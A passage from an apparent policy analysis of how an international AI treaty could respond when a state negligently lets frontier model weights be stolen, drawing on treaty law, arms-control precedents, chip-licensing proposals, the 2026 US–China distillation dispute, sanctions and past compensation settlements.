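A council like the chemical weapons treaty's would be harder to block. It might give State A 90 days to repair the flaw, as the chemical weapons council gave Syria 90 days to declare its weapons. If State A missed the deadline, the parties could suspend its vote by a two-thirds majority. State C could vote for the suspension even if it had suffered no loss. The parties could also refer the case to the Security Council, but State A could veto any sanctions there if it had a permanent seat.

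None of these procedures would award State B its $550 million, so it would still need a settlement or a court with jurisdiction. The ICAO case suggests that a treaty could also give its council power over reparation, but that a determined respondent can delay payment for years.

Negotiators could get around the veto by borrowing from snapback. For example, the treaty could guarantee its parties supplies of advanced chip-making equipment. If an independent technical panel confirmed that a party had left a serious security flaw unfixed, the guarantee would end for that party after 30 days unless the other parties voted to continue it. State A could not use its veto to keep its supplies. Requiring the panel's confirmation would make it harder for a rival to end the guarantee with a false accusation.

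This would work only if State A needed the equipment. Snapback against Iran also had earlier sanctions to restore, and Iran accepted the mechanism to get those sanctions lifted. The United States and China have never accepted anything comparable against themselves. They might if each believed the other was more likely to be careless, but then each would also expect the other to abuse the mechanism.

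### Keeping the inquiry from causing another leak

A treaty body would face the same secrecy problem as a court. Its inspectors would ask where the weights are, who can access them and which alarms failed, and another thief could use the answers.

The Montreal Protocol's confidentiality rules are unsuitable for an AI treaty. Committee members must protect information that they receive in confidence, and the public report must leave it out. However, the UNEP text lets any party request all the information behind a recommendation, provided that it keeps confidential material secret. That is reasonable for figures on refrigerant production, but in an AI treaty it would let a hostile party's intelligence service obtain a description of State A's security flaw through a written request.

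The MIRI draft has a similar weakness. Article X requires inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. An inquiry into an American developer could therefore give China whatever inspectors reported about the developer's defences. The technical body may also request copies of models trained under its supervision. These would be smaller than today's frontier models, but storing them would create another place where someone could steal weights.

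Governments have reason to worry that inspectors may spy on them. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff have confidentiality obligations and can face criminal penalties for leaks. Such penalties may discourage an employee from selling secrets, but they do little to deter a government that placed the employee there to collect them.

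A better approach is to limit the information that leaves the facility. Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test should ideally report only whether a party has complied, because a yes or no reveals almost nothing else. They warn that even a few kilobytes could contain valuable algorithms. For weight security, the inspectors could answer only agreed questions, as a neutral expert does in an arbitration, such as whether the developer fixed the reported flaw by the deadline.

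Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish the details only after the company has had time to fix it. A treaty body could similarly tell other parties at once that a theft had occurred, so that they could strengthen their defences, but withhold any technical details for two weeks while State A made repairs.

Short answers require the other parties to trust whoever gives them. State B might accept a bare "no" from a team that includes an expert it chose, but State C, which has nobody on the team, would have to vote on suspending State A's rights without seeing the evidence. Russia has already complained of biased investigators in a case where much of the evidence was public, and State A could more easily make the same complaint about a secret report.

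## Suspending cooperation or leaving the treaty

State A may be able to block a treaty council, but it cannot force other governments to keep cooperating with it. If State A refuses to repair its security, State B can suspend the AI treaty in its dealings with State A, or leave the treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the general rules on both. The United States has never ratified it, but the ICJ has said that the convention's rules on breach reflect customary law in many respects. Those rules would therefore largely apply to the United States as well as to China, which is a party.

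### What counts as a material breach

Under Article 60, only a material breach entitles other parties to suspend or terminate a treaty. A state commits one by repudiating the treaty without legal grounds, or by violating "a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty".

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the convention is based, uses "material" rather than "fundamental" because "fundamental" might suggest that only a treaty's central provisions count. A supporting provision can also be essential if other states would not have joined without it. In a treaty to halt dangerous AI development, weight security could qualify, because a halt achieves little if outsiders can steal existing models and develop them further.

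The definition of material breach refers only to the importance of the provision, so read literally it would cover even a trivial lapse in an essential duty. But the Commission agreed unanimously that the breach must be serious, and the American Law Institute's restatement of foreign relations law likewise requires a significant violation.

Two ICJ decisions suggest how judges would apply this to a leak. In 1971, the Court advised that the UN had validly ended South Africa's mandate over Namibia, which South Africa had deliberately and persistently violated. In 2011, it rejected Greece's argument that what is now North Macedonia had materially breached an agreement between them. The only breach Greece had proved was the use of a prohibited symbol, which had stopped in 2004.

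For weight security, the likely results are:

- **A leak despite good security.** This does not breach a due diligence duty at all.
- **One leak after an ignored warning.** State B can argue that eight months of inaction was a serious violation of an essential duty. State A can reply that it made one mistake and has corrected it. A tribunal could decide either way.
- **Continued refusal after the leak.** If State A leaves the flaw open or exempts its developer from inspection, the breach is almost certainly material.
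- **Rejection of the duty.** If State A announces that the duty no longer binds it, without legal grounds, that is repudiation, and State B need not wait for a theft.

State A's response to the leak may therefore matter more than the leak itself. Negotiators could remove some of the doubt by stating in the treaty that a serious flaw left unfixed 90 days after an inspector's warning counts as a material breach.

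### Who may suspend the treaty, and how long it takes

Under Article 60, State B, as a party specially affected by the breach, may suspend all or part of the treaty between itself and State A. Terminating the treaty or expelling State A requires the unanimous agreement of every party except State A, so a single ally of State A could block either.

State B could therefore stop sending State A equipment that the treaty promised, but it would still owe State C its own duty to keep model weights secure. Article 60 releases a party from its duties to everyone only if a material breach radically changes every party's position. Article 42 of the ILC Articles sets much the same test, and one negligent leak would probably not meet it here either.

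Article 65 sets out the procedure:

1. State B notifies the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why.
2. It waits at least three months, unless the matter is especially urgent.
3. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, for example through negotiation or arbitration.
4. If they have not settled the matter within 12 months of the objection, Article 66 allows either side to start conciliation before five conciliators. Their report does not bind anyone.

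State A would certainly object. If State B gave notice on 1 March and State A objected at the end of May, the conciliators might not report until September two years later. The convention does not say clearly what State B may do in the meantime. The International Law Commission expected each government in a deadlock to act "as good faith demands", but the two states could easily disagree about what that requires.

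A state that terminates a treaty too early can lose its case. In May 1992, Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating its Danube dam treaty with Czechoslovakia. The ICJ held that the termination was premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river. Waiting too long is also risky, because under Article 45 a state loses the right to rely on a breach if it learns the facts and then behaves as though the treaty remains in operation. State B should therefore reserve its rights in writing if it continues normal cooperation while investigating the leak.

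### Suspension, countermeasures and withdrawal

State B could stop delivering chip-making equipment under any of three legal rules, and the choice affects how long it must wait and what else it gives up.

| | Suspension for material breach | Countermeasure | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason required | Material breach of this treaty | Breach of any obligation owed to State B | Whatever the exit clause requires, which may not include a breach |
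| What State B can stop | Its duties to State A under this treaty | Most duties it owes State A, including under other treaties | All its duties under this treaty, to every party |
| Usual notice | Three months | Short, or none in urgent cases | The period in the exit clause |
| Return to normal | The treaty can resume, and State B must not obstruct this | State B must resume once State A complies | State B would have to join again |

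Suspension is based on reciprocity. In the Commission's words, a party "cannot be called upon to fulfil its obligations" when the other party fails to fulfil its own. Countermeasures do not require the three-month wait, so State B would probably begin with a countermeasure and give notice of suspension at the same time.

Withdrawal is more drastic. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can withdraw only from the whole treaty, not from a single chapter. If there is no exit clause, the state generally needs the consent of all parties, or evidence that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state relying on the parties' intention or the nature of the treaty must give at least 12 months' notice.

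The careless state can also use an exit clause. State A might leave to avoid further inspections, but it would still owe State B compensation for the leak, because withdrawal does not cancel rights and obligations that arose earlier.

### How the INF Treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation and accused the United States of violating the treaty.

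In December 2018, the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. On 2 February 2019, it suspended its own obligations, citing Russia's material breach, and gave the six months' notice required by the exit clause. Russia suspended its obligations in response. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the old limits.

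This failed to secure compliance. Russia kept the missile, and both countries became legally free to build more. American officials could reply that the treaty was already restraining only one side. But President Trump had also complained that China was free to build such missiles, so Russia's breach was not the only reason for leaving. The Commission observed in 1966 that states often decide to end a treaty for quite different reasons and cite a breach mainly as a pretext. A leak of model weights could similarly give a government an excuse to leave an AI treaty it already found inconvenient.

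### Russia, the United States and New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and provided for inspections and data exchanges. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation but, as The Moscow Times notes, did not withdraw. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia stopped stockpile data exchanges and on-site inspections but said it would keep to the central limits. Its conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks.

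Neither condition concerned American compliance with New START. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) records that Russia also alleged American non-compliance, which would have been a more relevant ground. A breach of some other rule may justify a countermeasure, but under Article 60 a state can suspend a treaty only for a material breach of that treaty. The United States called the Russian suspension legally invalid.

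In March 2023, the United States responded by ending its twice-yearly reports to Russia on American nuclear forces. In June, it also stopped notifying Russia of missile movements and sharing data from missile tests, and it revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It described these steps as reversible countermeasures and offered to end them if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not.

Both governments said they would keep observing the warhead limits, so suspending part of the treaty did not immediately end the rest. But they had suspended the part that let each check the other's compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that losing shared information and a regular channel for dialogue encourages governments to plan for the worst.

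New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year. President Trump initially praised the idea, but in January he said that if the treaty expired, the two countries would make a better agreement. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that Trump again called for a new treaty on the day New START expired, though no negotiations were under way. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the expiry left the two countries without a treaty limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972.

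Little has changed since. In late September, the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to a Russian state media article (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but their agreement did not replace the treaty's limits.

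### Klaus Fuchs and British access to nuclear secrets

The closest precedent for a leak is older and did not depend on a material breach. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British mission at Los Alamos, worked on the American atomic bomb and passed designs to the Soviet Union. British police arrested him on 2 February 1950.

At the time, Britain was trying to restore its close wartime nuclear cooperation with the United States. An American law had cut off most of it in 1946, and the two governments and Canada had been discussing a much fuller partnership since September 1949. Fuchs's arrest stopped the talks. They were already difficult, partly because American officials wanted bomb production concentrated in North America, so the talks might have failed even without the arrest.

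Britain lost access to American designs and had to do more of the work itself. It tested its own bomb in October 1952. The two countries restored broad cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had developed a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Sputnik satellite had alarmed the American government. American interest in British help probably mattered more to that decision than any improvement in British security.

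Withholding cooperation could limit what another British spy might learn, but it could not recover the secrets, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949. Under an AI treaty, limiting further losses is likewise a good reason to stop sending State A new models while its security is weak, even if State B has no hope of forcing State A to pay. The United States had no continuing duty to supply what it withheld, so its response was retorsion. An AI treaty that guaranteed access to shared models would need a clause allowing a party to pause that access after a leak.

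### What an AI agreement could withhold

States can withhold only benefits that they control and that State A wants. An AI agreement might offer five kinds of benefit, and suspending each has different side effects.

| Benefit | Who suffers if State B withholds it | Can State B restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared models | State A's researchers, companies and public services | Quickly, if State B hosts the model |
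| Chips | State A's developers and State B's exporters | Deliveries can resume, but State A cannot recover the lost time and may have found another supplier |
| Computing capacity | Users in State A who rent data centres in State B, and the owners of those data centres | Within hours if the machines are still free, though users may not trust the service again |
| Threat intelligence | State A first, then anyone whom the next thieves attack | Future warnings can resume, but an old warning may be useless |
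| Joint research | Both states' scientists and anyone relying on their safety work | Partly; funding can return, but a team may have broken up |

Withholding shared models is an option for State B only if it keeps control of access to them. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses an arrangement in which states share models on secure chips so that nobody can take access away later. This would reassure a state that feared being cut off, but State B could then withhold only future models.

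Computing capacity is the easiest benefit to suspend, but it is also among the easiest to suspend too broadly. A hospital in State A, for example, may run its scheduling system in the same State B data centre as an AI developer. Suspending the developer's account would put some pressure on State A, but suspending every account would harm people who had nothing to do with the leak. The treaty should therefore distinguish between large training runs and ordinary use.

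### When a suspension makes the next leak likelier

Suspending security cooperation can harm the state that suspends it. If State B detects thieves preparing to attack State A's developer and does not pass on the warning, the thieves may steal another model and use it against State B. State A may also retaliate by ending inspections or abandoning its own security standards, leaving both states with less information and fewer obligations, as happened with New START.

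Suppose the chance of another damaging theft in the next year is 10% if State B keeps sharing threat intelligence but State A leaves the flaw open. If State B withholds the intelligence and the flaw stays open, the chance rises to 15%. If the pressure leads State A to repair the flaw, State B resumes sharing and the chance falls to 4%. On these invented figures, withholding intelligence reduces the overall risk only if State A is more than about 45% likely to repair the flaw in response.

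Withholding chips is a better choice. If State A refuses to repair the flaw, the chance of another theft stays at roughly 10%, because a delayed chip delivery does not stop its security staff from detecting attacks. State B's exporters lose sales, but State B's networks are no less safe. Withholding chips could therefore be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of persuading State A to repair the flaw.

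The parties could use this difference to write a graduated response into the treaty. Article 60 leaves room for special provisions on breach, so the response need not follow the convention's timetable:

1. When an independent expert confirms a serious flaw, State B pauses joint research and access to new models.
2. If the flaw is still open after 30 days, State B cuts chip deliveries by a quarter. It cuts them by another quarter of the original amount every 30 days, so that they stop completely on day 120.
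3. When the expert confirms the repair, State B restores every benefit within a week.

Threat warnings, help with repairs, inspections and the duty to keep weights secure would continue throughout. State A would have a reason to act early, and State B could respond without abandoning the treaty.

New START offers only limited support for this approach. Two hostile governments said for three years that they were observing the warhead limits after suspending other parts of the treaty. But they also suspended inspections, which an AI treaty would have to protect better. A graduated response also depends on State A wanting the benefits. A major power with its own chips and models might accept losing all the benefits and still demand the threat warnings.

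### Switches that could halt another state's computing

Some researchers have proposed giving parties a stronger way to apply pressure through the AI chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie describe an extra processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with an AI chip, that could check or restrict what the chip does. In one version, the chip would stop working unless it had an operating licence, which is a digitally signed permission. If each bloc of countries had to approve the other's licences, each could disable much of the other's AI computing.

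Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use this power regularly. Its purpose would be to give a country that was falling behind enough leverage to negotiate a slowdown or access to technology. After a leak, State B could refuse to renew State A's licences until State A had closed the flaw. This would work faster than stopping deliveries because it would affect chips State A already had.

Scher and colleagues mention related options that their draft treaty leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install switches that permanently shut down each other's large chip clusters. They could also require several parties to license all new chips, or put important infrastructure in third countries, where others could seize it. For a temporary suspension, licences would be much better than permanent shutdown, since State B could resume renewing them.

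None of this is ready for use between rival powers. Aarne and Petrie point out that manufacturers usually design commercial security features for lower stakes. States would need to agree on a trustworthy design, supervise its production and deal with existing chips that lack it. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has flaws that would let a chip's owner bypass remote monitoring.

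The most worrying failure would be one-sided. If State A secretly found a way to free its chips from the licences, it could refuse State B's licences, and State B could not respond in kind. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements based only on verification are likely to be more stable. Under such agreements, if one side stops complying, the other can quickly stop too, so cheating first brings less advantage.

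Such a system would also do little about the weights already stolen, because the criminals could run them on a small cluster without the new hardware. Even inside a licensed system, thieves might need to compromise only one device to extract a model.

### Exit clauses and the restraint of reputation

Arms control treaties often allow a party to leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues follows this model and requires 12 months' notice, but adds much stricter conditions. During the notice period, the departing state must place all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the treaty's Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could still face the Protective Actions described earlier.

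If a state complied with these conditions, they would prevent it from leaving just to start a race. But a government determined to leave may not cooperate in removing its most valuable machines, and nobody could easily compel the United States or China to do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

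The clause would also be a poor remedy for State B. If State B wanted to leave because State A kept leaking models, State B would have to give up its chips, while State A would keep its own by staying in the treaty. State B would do better to suspend part of the treaty.

Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months, so that the parties can leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that is trying to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre to date took about that long to build. Koremenos and Nau found that more than two-thirds of the 86 international agreements they studied had longer notice periods. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

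For weight security, the length of the notice period matters because the other parties need time to act before State A's duty ends. Neither four months nor twelve would prevent a theft, since a thief can copy a model in hours. If State B's developers keep models in State A's data centres, four months might be enough to move them but would be too short to replace a major source of computing power.

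Finke assumes that the parties cannot shut down each other's computing. In that case, only minor material pressures would restrain the great powers, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. This restraint would be stronger if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with others, which Finke considers uncertain.

Past withdrawals suggest that major powers can withstand the damage to their reputation from leaving a treaty. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. It also left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and then gave notice of withdrawal again. Other governments still negotiate with it. Reputation may matter more to a developer, because its foreign customers can switch to other suppliers after a leak. The developer may then press State A's government to improve security.

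A treaty could also make exit less dangerous by requiring a state to keep model weights secure after it leaves. In its 1966 commentary, the Commission cites a convention on nuclear ships under which liability for an accident continues for a time after the convention ends, if the ship was licensed while the convention was in force. An AI treaty could similarly require a departing state to protect every model its developers trained before its withdrawal took effect, for as long as the model remained dangerous.

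## Sanctions, settlements and payments between major powers

When no court or council can bind a major power, other governments can still put pressure on it or negotiate a payment. When major powers have pressured each other over stolen technology, the thieves have mostly been the accused state's own agents or companies. State A, by contrast, failed to stop thieves it did not control. Those earlier cases still show what a strong government will concede under pressure and how long the concession lasts.

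### The 2015 understanding on commercial cyber theft

For years, the United States had accused Chinese military hackers of stealing from American companies to help Chinese competitors. In April 2015, President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreigners who profited from such thefts. In August, American officials signaled that they were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. About two weeks before President Xi's visit to Washington in late September, China sent its security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

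On 25 September, the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also promised to help each other investigate cybercrime coming from their territory and to set up a hotline. The understanding was not a treaty, and China did not admit any past theft. The United States did not impose the sanctions.

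Thefts did fall, but the decline began in 2014, more than a year before the understanding. The security company FireEye, which tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China, counted about 60 network break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. It attributed the decline partly to President Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and to public exposure of the hackers, including American criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Some groups may also have become better at hiding. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The threat of sanctions probably produced a real reduction that lasted two or three years.

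The same wording would not help State B, because State A neither stole its developer's weights nor knowingly supported the thieves. State A could ignore its inspector for eight months without breaking such a promise. The 2015 promise also covered only theft for commercial advantage, so it would not apply to an intelligence service that stole weights for military use. The commitment to help with investigations is more relevant, because State B could use one like it to ask State A for logs or State D to seize a server.

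Pressure might work better on a careless government than on one that steals, because State A would benefit from fixing the flaw, whereas China had to give up something valuable in 2015. However, State A might find it harder to comply. A president can order military hackers to stop, but needs laws, inspectors and several months to change how a private company protects its servers.

### Charges, sanctions and export restrictions

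The United States returned to unilateral measures after 2017. In December 2018, it charged two Chinese nationals over a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Defendants in such cases usually stay in China, and none of the five officers charged in 2014 has stood trial. An exception is Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted aircraft engine technology and was arrested by Belgian police in 2018. An American court later sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison, but Xu returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

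Export restrictions have had more effect. In October 2018, the US Commerce Department cut off the state-backed chipmaker Fujian Jinhua from American equipment, shortly before prosecutors charged it with stealing designs from the American company Micron. The firm's plans to mass-produce memory chips stalled. In February 2024, an American judge acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved their case. A government does not need to prove theft before limiting its own exports, because such limits are normally lawful as retorsion. It can therefore act quickly, but it can also seriously damage a company that a court later clears.

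A newer American law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, allows sanctions over significant theft of trade secrets. The State Department first used it on 24 February 2026, against the Russian broker Sergey Zelenyuk, the company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). State B could use a similar law against anyone who sold copies of the stolen weights. Such sanctions would affect people whom State B's police cannot arrest, but they would have little effect on a gang that keeps its money in cryptocurrency and never deals with State B's banks.

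Sanctioning State A's developer would be harder to justify, since the developer is also a victim of the theft. As a milder option, State B's ministries could stop buying the developer's services until an auditor has approved its security.

### Copying a model through its outputs

The closest current dispute is over distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. Lawfare reports that Anthropic accused Chinese labs of generating 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Developers often use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but objects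 to covert, industrial-scale distillation of proprietary American models.

Someone who distils a model collects its answers and uses them to train a different model, without obtaining the original's weights. This takes time and a lot of computing power, and the result is usually weaker than the original. Kratsios accepts that foreign actors cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A thief who copies the weights, by contrast, has the complete model. A developer can also interrupt distillation by closing accounts or limiting what its model reveals, but neither measure works against a stolen copy.

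The duty also falls on different governments in the two problems. A weight-security duty binds the state that hosts the developer, so if thieves stole weights from an American company, the United States would be in State A's position. In the distillation dispute, the United States is complaining about companies in China. A treaty that only required states to prevent the theft of weights would not cover distillation, so negotiators who wanted to cover it would have to add a separate duty for states to restrain the companies doing the copying.

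### The American accusation and China's answer

In April 2026, Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The day before, a House of Representatives committee had approved a bill that would require the government to identify the companies responsible and would authorise sanctions on them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message on 24 April.

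The dispute grew in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. The White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create it, and threatened sanctions (Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026)). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is the closest the United States has come to alleging a failure to prevent, because a government that knows what its companies are doing can be expected to stop them if it has a duty to. But the agencies cited no international obligation that China had broken.

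China rejects both the accusations of distillation and the way the United States characterizes the practice. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said that the July accusations had no evidence or legal backing and reflected a double standard, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly see the accusations as the start of a new round of technology controls.

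Some American commentators also find the US position inconsistent. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) points out that on 1 September the Justice Department argued in court that training AI models on copyrighted text is fair use, and that about a week later the security agencies called training on American models' outputs malicious. The two positions can be partly reconciled, since using fake accounts and breaking a service's terms raise issues that copyright law does not. But they make it harder to persuade other governments that distillation is theft. A weight-security treaty would avoid this argument, because hardly anyone regards breaking into a developer's servers to copy its model as normal business practice.

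### What the pressure achieved in 2026

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American interagency committee agreed in 2025 to put DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on the Entity List, which would make it hard for them to buy American technology. In June 2026, the administration still had not listed them because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing.

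The United States did impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies on 19 October, but for the theft of Google's AI secrets rather than for distillation. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) records the Treasury's part in them. The five targets were companies and investment entities connected to Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom an American jury had convicted of the theft earlier in the year (IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026)). They included the start-up Ding had founded in Shanghai and others linked to its investors. The United States could rely on Ding's conviction, but it had no conviction for distillation.

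Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry also objected to an American order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry urged the United States to revoke its measures and make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. So the dispute did not stop the two governments from talking, but China offered no concession on the theft.

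The measures that slowed Chinese developers did not need their consent. People familiar with the matter told reporters that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). A US rule that took effect on 19 November also requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power altogether.

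This evidence comes from anonymous sources within weeks of the new rule. Z.AI still released a smaller model on 23 November that it says matches much larger ones. The restrictions also affect third countries. The Business Times reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

No Chinese company or authority has publicly admitted wrongdoing, paid compensation or promised to stop. The United States has delayed its rivals without getting them to accept a duty. Delay would help State B much less, because the criminals who hold State A's weights do not need to train anything and restricting State A's chips would not slow them down. State B would have to use the restrictions to bargain for something, such as a repaired flaw or a payment.

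Just Security argues that a government gains more leverage from optional sanctions than from mandatory ones, because it can postpone optional sanctions while the other side changes its behaviour. The 2015 understanding supports this, since China made a promise before any sanctions took effect. But the postponed blacklist of 2026 shows the weakness of this approach. If the target believes that the other government is too worried about trade to act, it has little reason to concede.

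### Paying without admitting liability

Major powers sometimes pay for harm they have caused abroad, usually through a negotiated agreement that leaves open whether they were legally responsible.

| Incident | Payment | Time to agreement | How the agreement treated liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination of Japanese fishermen by an American bomb test, 1954 | United States paid Japan $2 million | 10 months | Paid "without reference to the question of legal liability" |
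| Crash of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 in Canada, 1978 | Soviet Union paid C$3 million | 3¼ years | Settled everything without mentioning liability |
| American shooting down of Iran Air flight 655, 1988 | $131.8 million in total, including $61.8 million for victims' families | 7½ years | Expressed "deep regret", but paid *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour |
| American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | $4.5 million for the victims and $28 million for the embassy | Under 3 months for the victims, 7 months for the embassy | Described the payment to the victims as voluntary |

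The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a small nuclear reactor, broke up in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada spent about C$14 million on finding and removing the debris, with American help. It claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs such as the salaries of staff it would have employed anyway. Canada had a very strong legal position, because both countries were bound by the 1972 convention on space objects, which imposes absolute liability. It still accepted C$3 million, about half its claim. The 1981 agreement describes the payment as "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with" the satellite's disintegration, and does not mention the convention.

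In July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States in the ICJ the following year. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the Court had ruled on its jurisdiction, and Iran dropped the case. The families of Iranian victims were to receive $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. Most of the rest of the settlement money went to unrelated claims about banks. Iran obtained no admission of wrongdoing, but its lawsuit gave the Americans a reason to negotiate, even though the two countries had no diplomatic relations.

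The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the best precedent for a claim between the United States and China. American aircraft hit the embassy on the night of 7 May, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton apologised and the United States blamed faulty targeting information. China never accepted that explanation, but the two governments still reached a settlement. In July, the United States agreed to a payment for the families and the injured. In December, it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings in China. China received the $28 million in January 2001, after Congress approved it.

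Several features of these agreements make payment easier. The money can go to the victims, so that it looks like a humanitarian gesture. With a lump sum, the state doesn't have to specify which losses it accepts. The paying government can express regret for the deaths without admitting that it broke the law. Two-way payments, as in the Belgrade case, let both governments report that they obtained something. Russia's payment over the *Arctic Sunrise* worked in much the same way, though it followed an arbitral award.

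All of these payments were for harm caused by a state's own bombs, missiles or satellite, so nobody could seriously dispute its source. The amounts were also small for the governments concerned. State B is claiming a much larger sum for an attack that criminals carried out.

### A settlement for the invented leak

The price of a settlement depends on each side's alternatives as well as on the damage. Suppose State B has stopped supplying chip-making equipment to State A, which costs State A $20 million a month, and State A expects the dispute to last 18 months. State A would gain by paying up to $360 million to end the dispute now. State B has no court to go to, so financially any payment is better than none, but its government needs at least $120 million to satisfy the hospitals and companies that the attackers harmed. The two states could therefore settle for anything between $120 million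 and $360 million.

If State A found another supplier within four months, the dispute would cost it only $80 million and it would no longer have a financial reason to meet State B's minimum, even though the $550 million loss would be the same. A small state with no essential exports could therefore suffer enormous damage and receive nothing.

An agreement at $200 million might contain these terms:

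1. State A makes a voluntary payment into a fund for the hospitals and companies that the attackers damaged.
2. State A expresses regret for the damage, and both governments record that the payment implies no liability.
3. State A lets an agreed expert confirm within 60 days that the developer has closed the flaw.
4. State B resumes its deliveries and gives up its claims for attacks that occurred before the agreement.

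The limit in the fourth term is important because copies of State A's model will go on circulating. Canada could safely accept a "full and final" settlement because the debris had finished falling. But if State B gave up every claim connected with the leak, it could not reopen the matter if attackers used the model against its banks a year later. State A would want the broader wording for this reason, and might pay more to get it.

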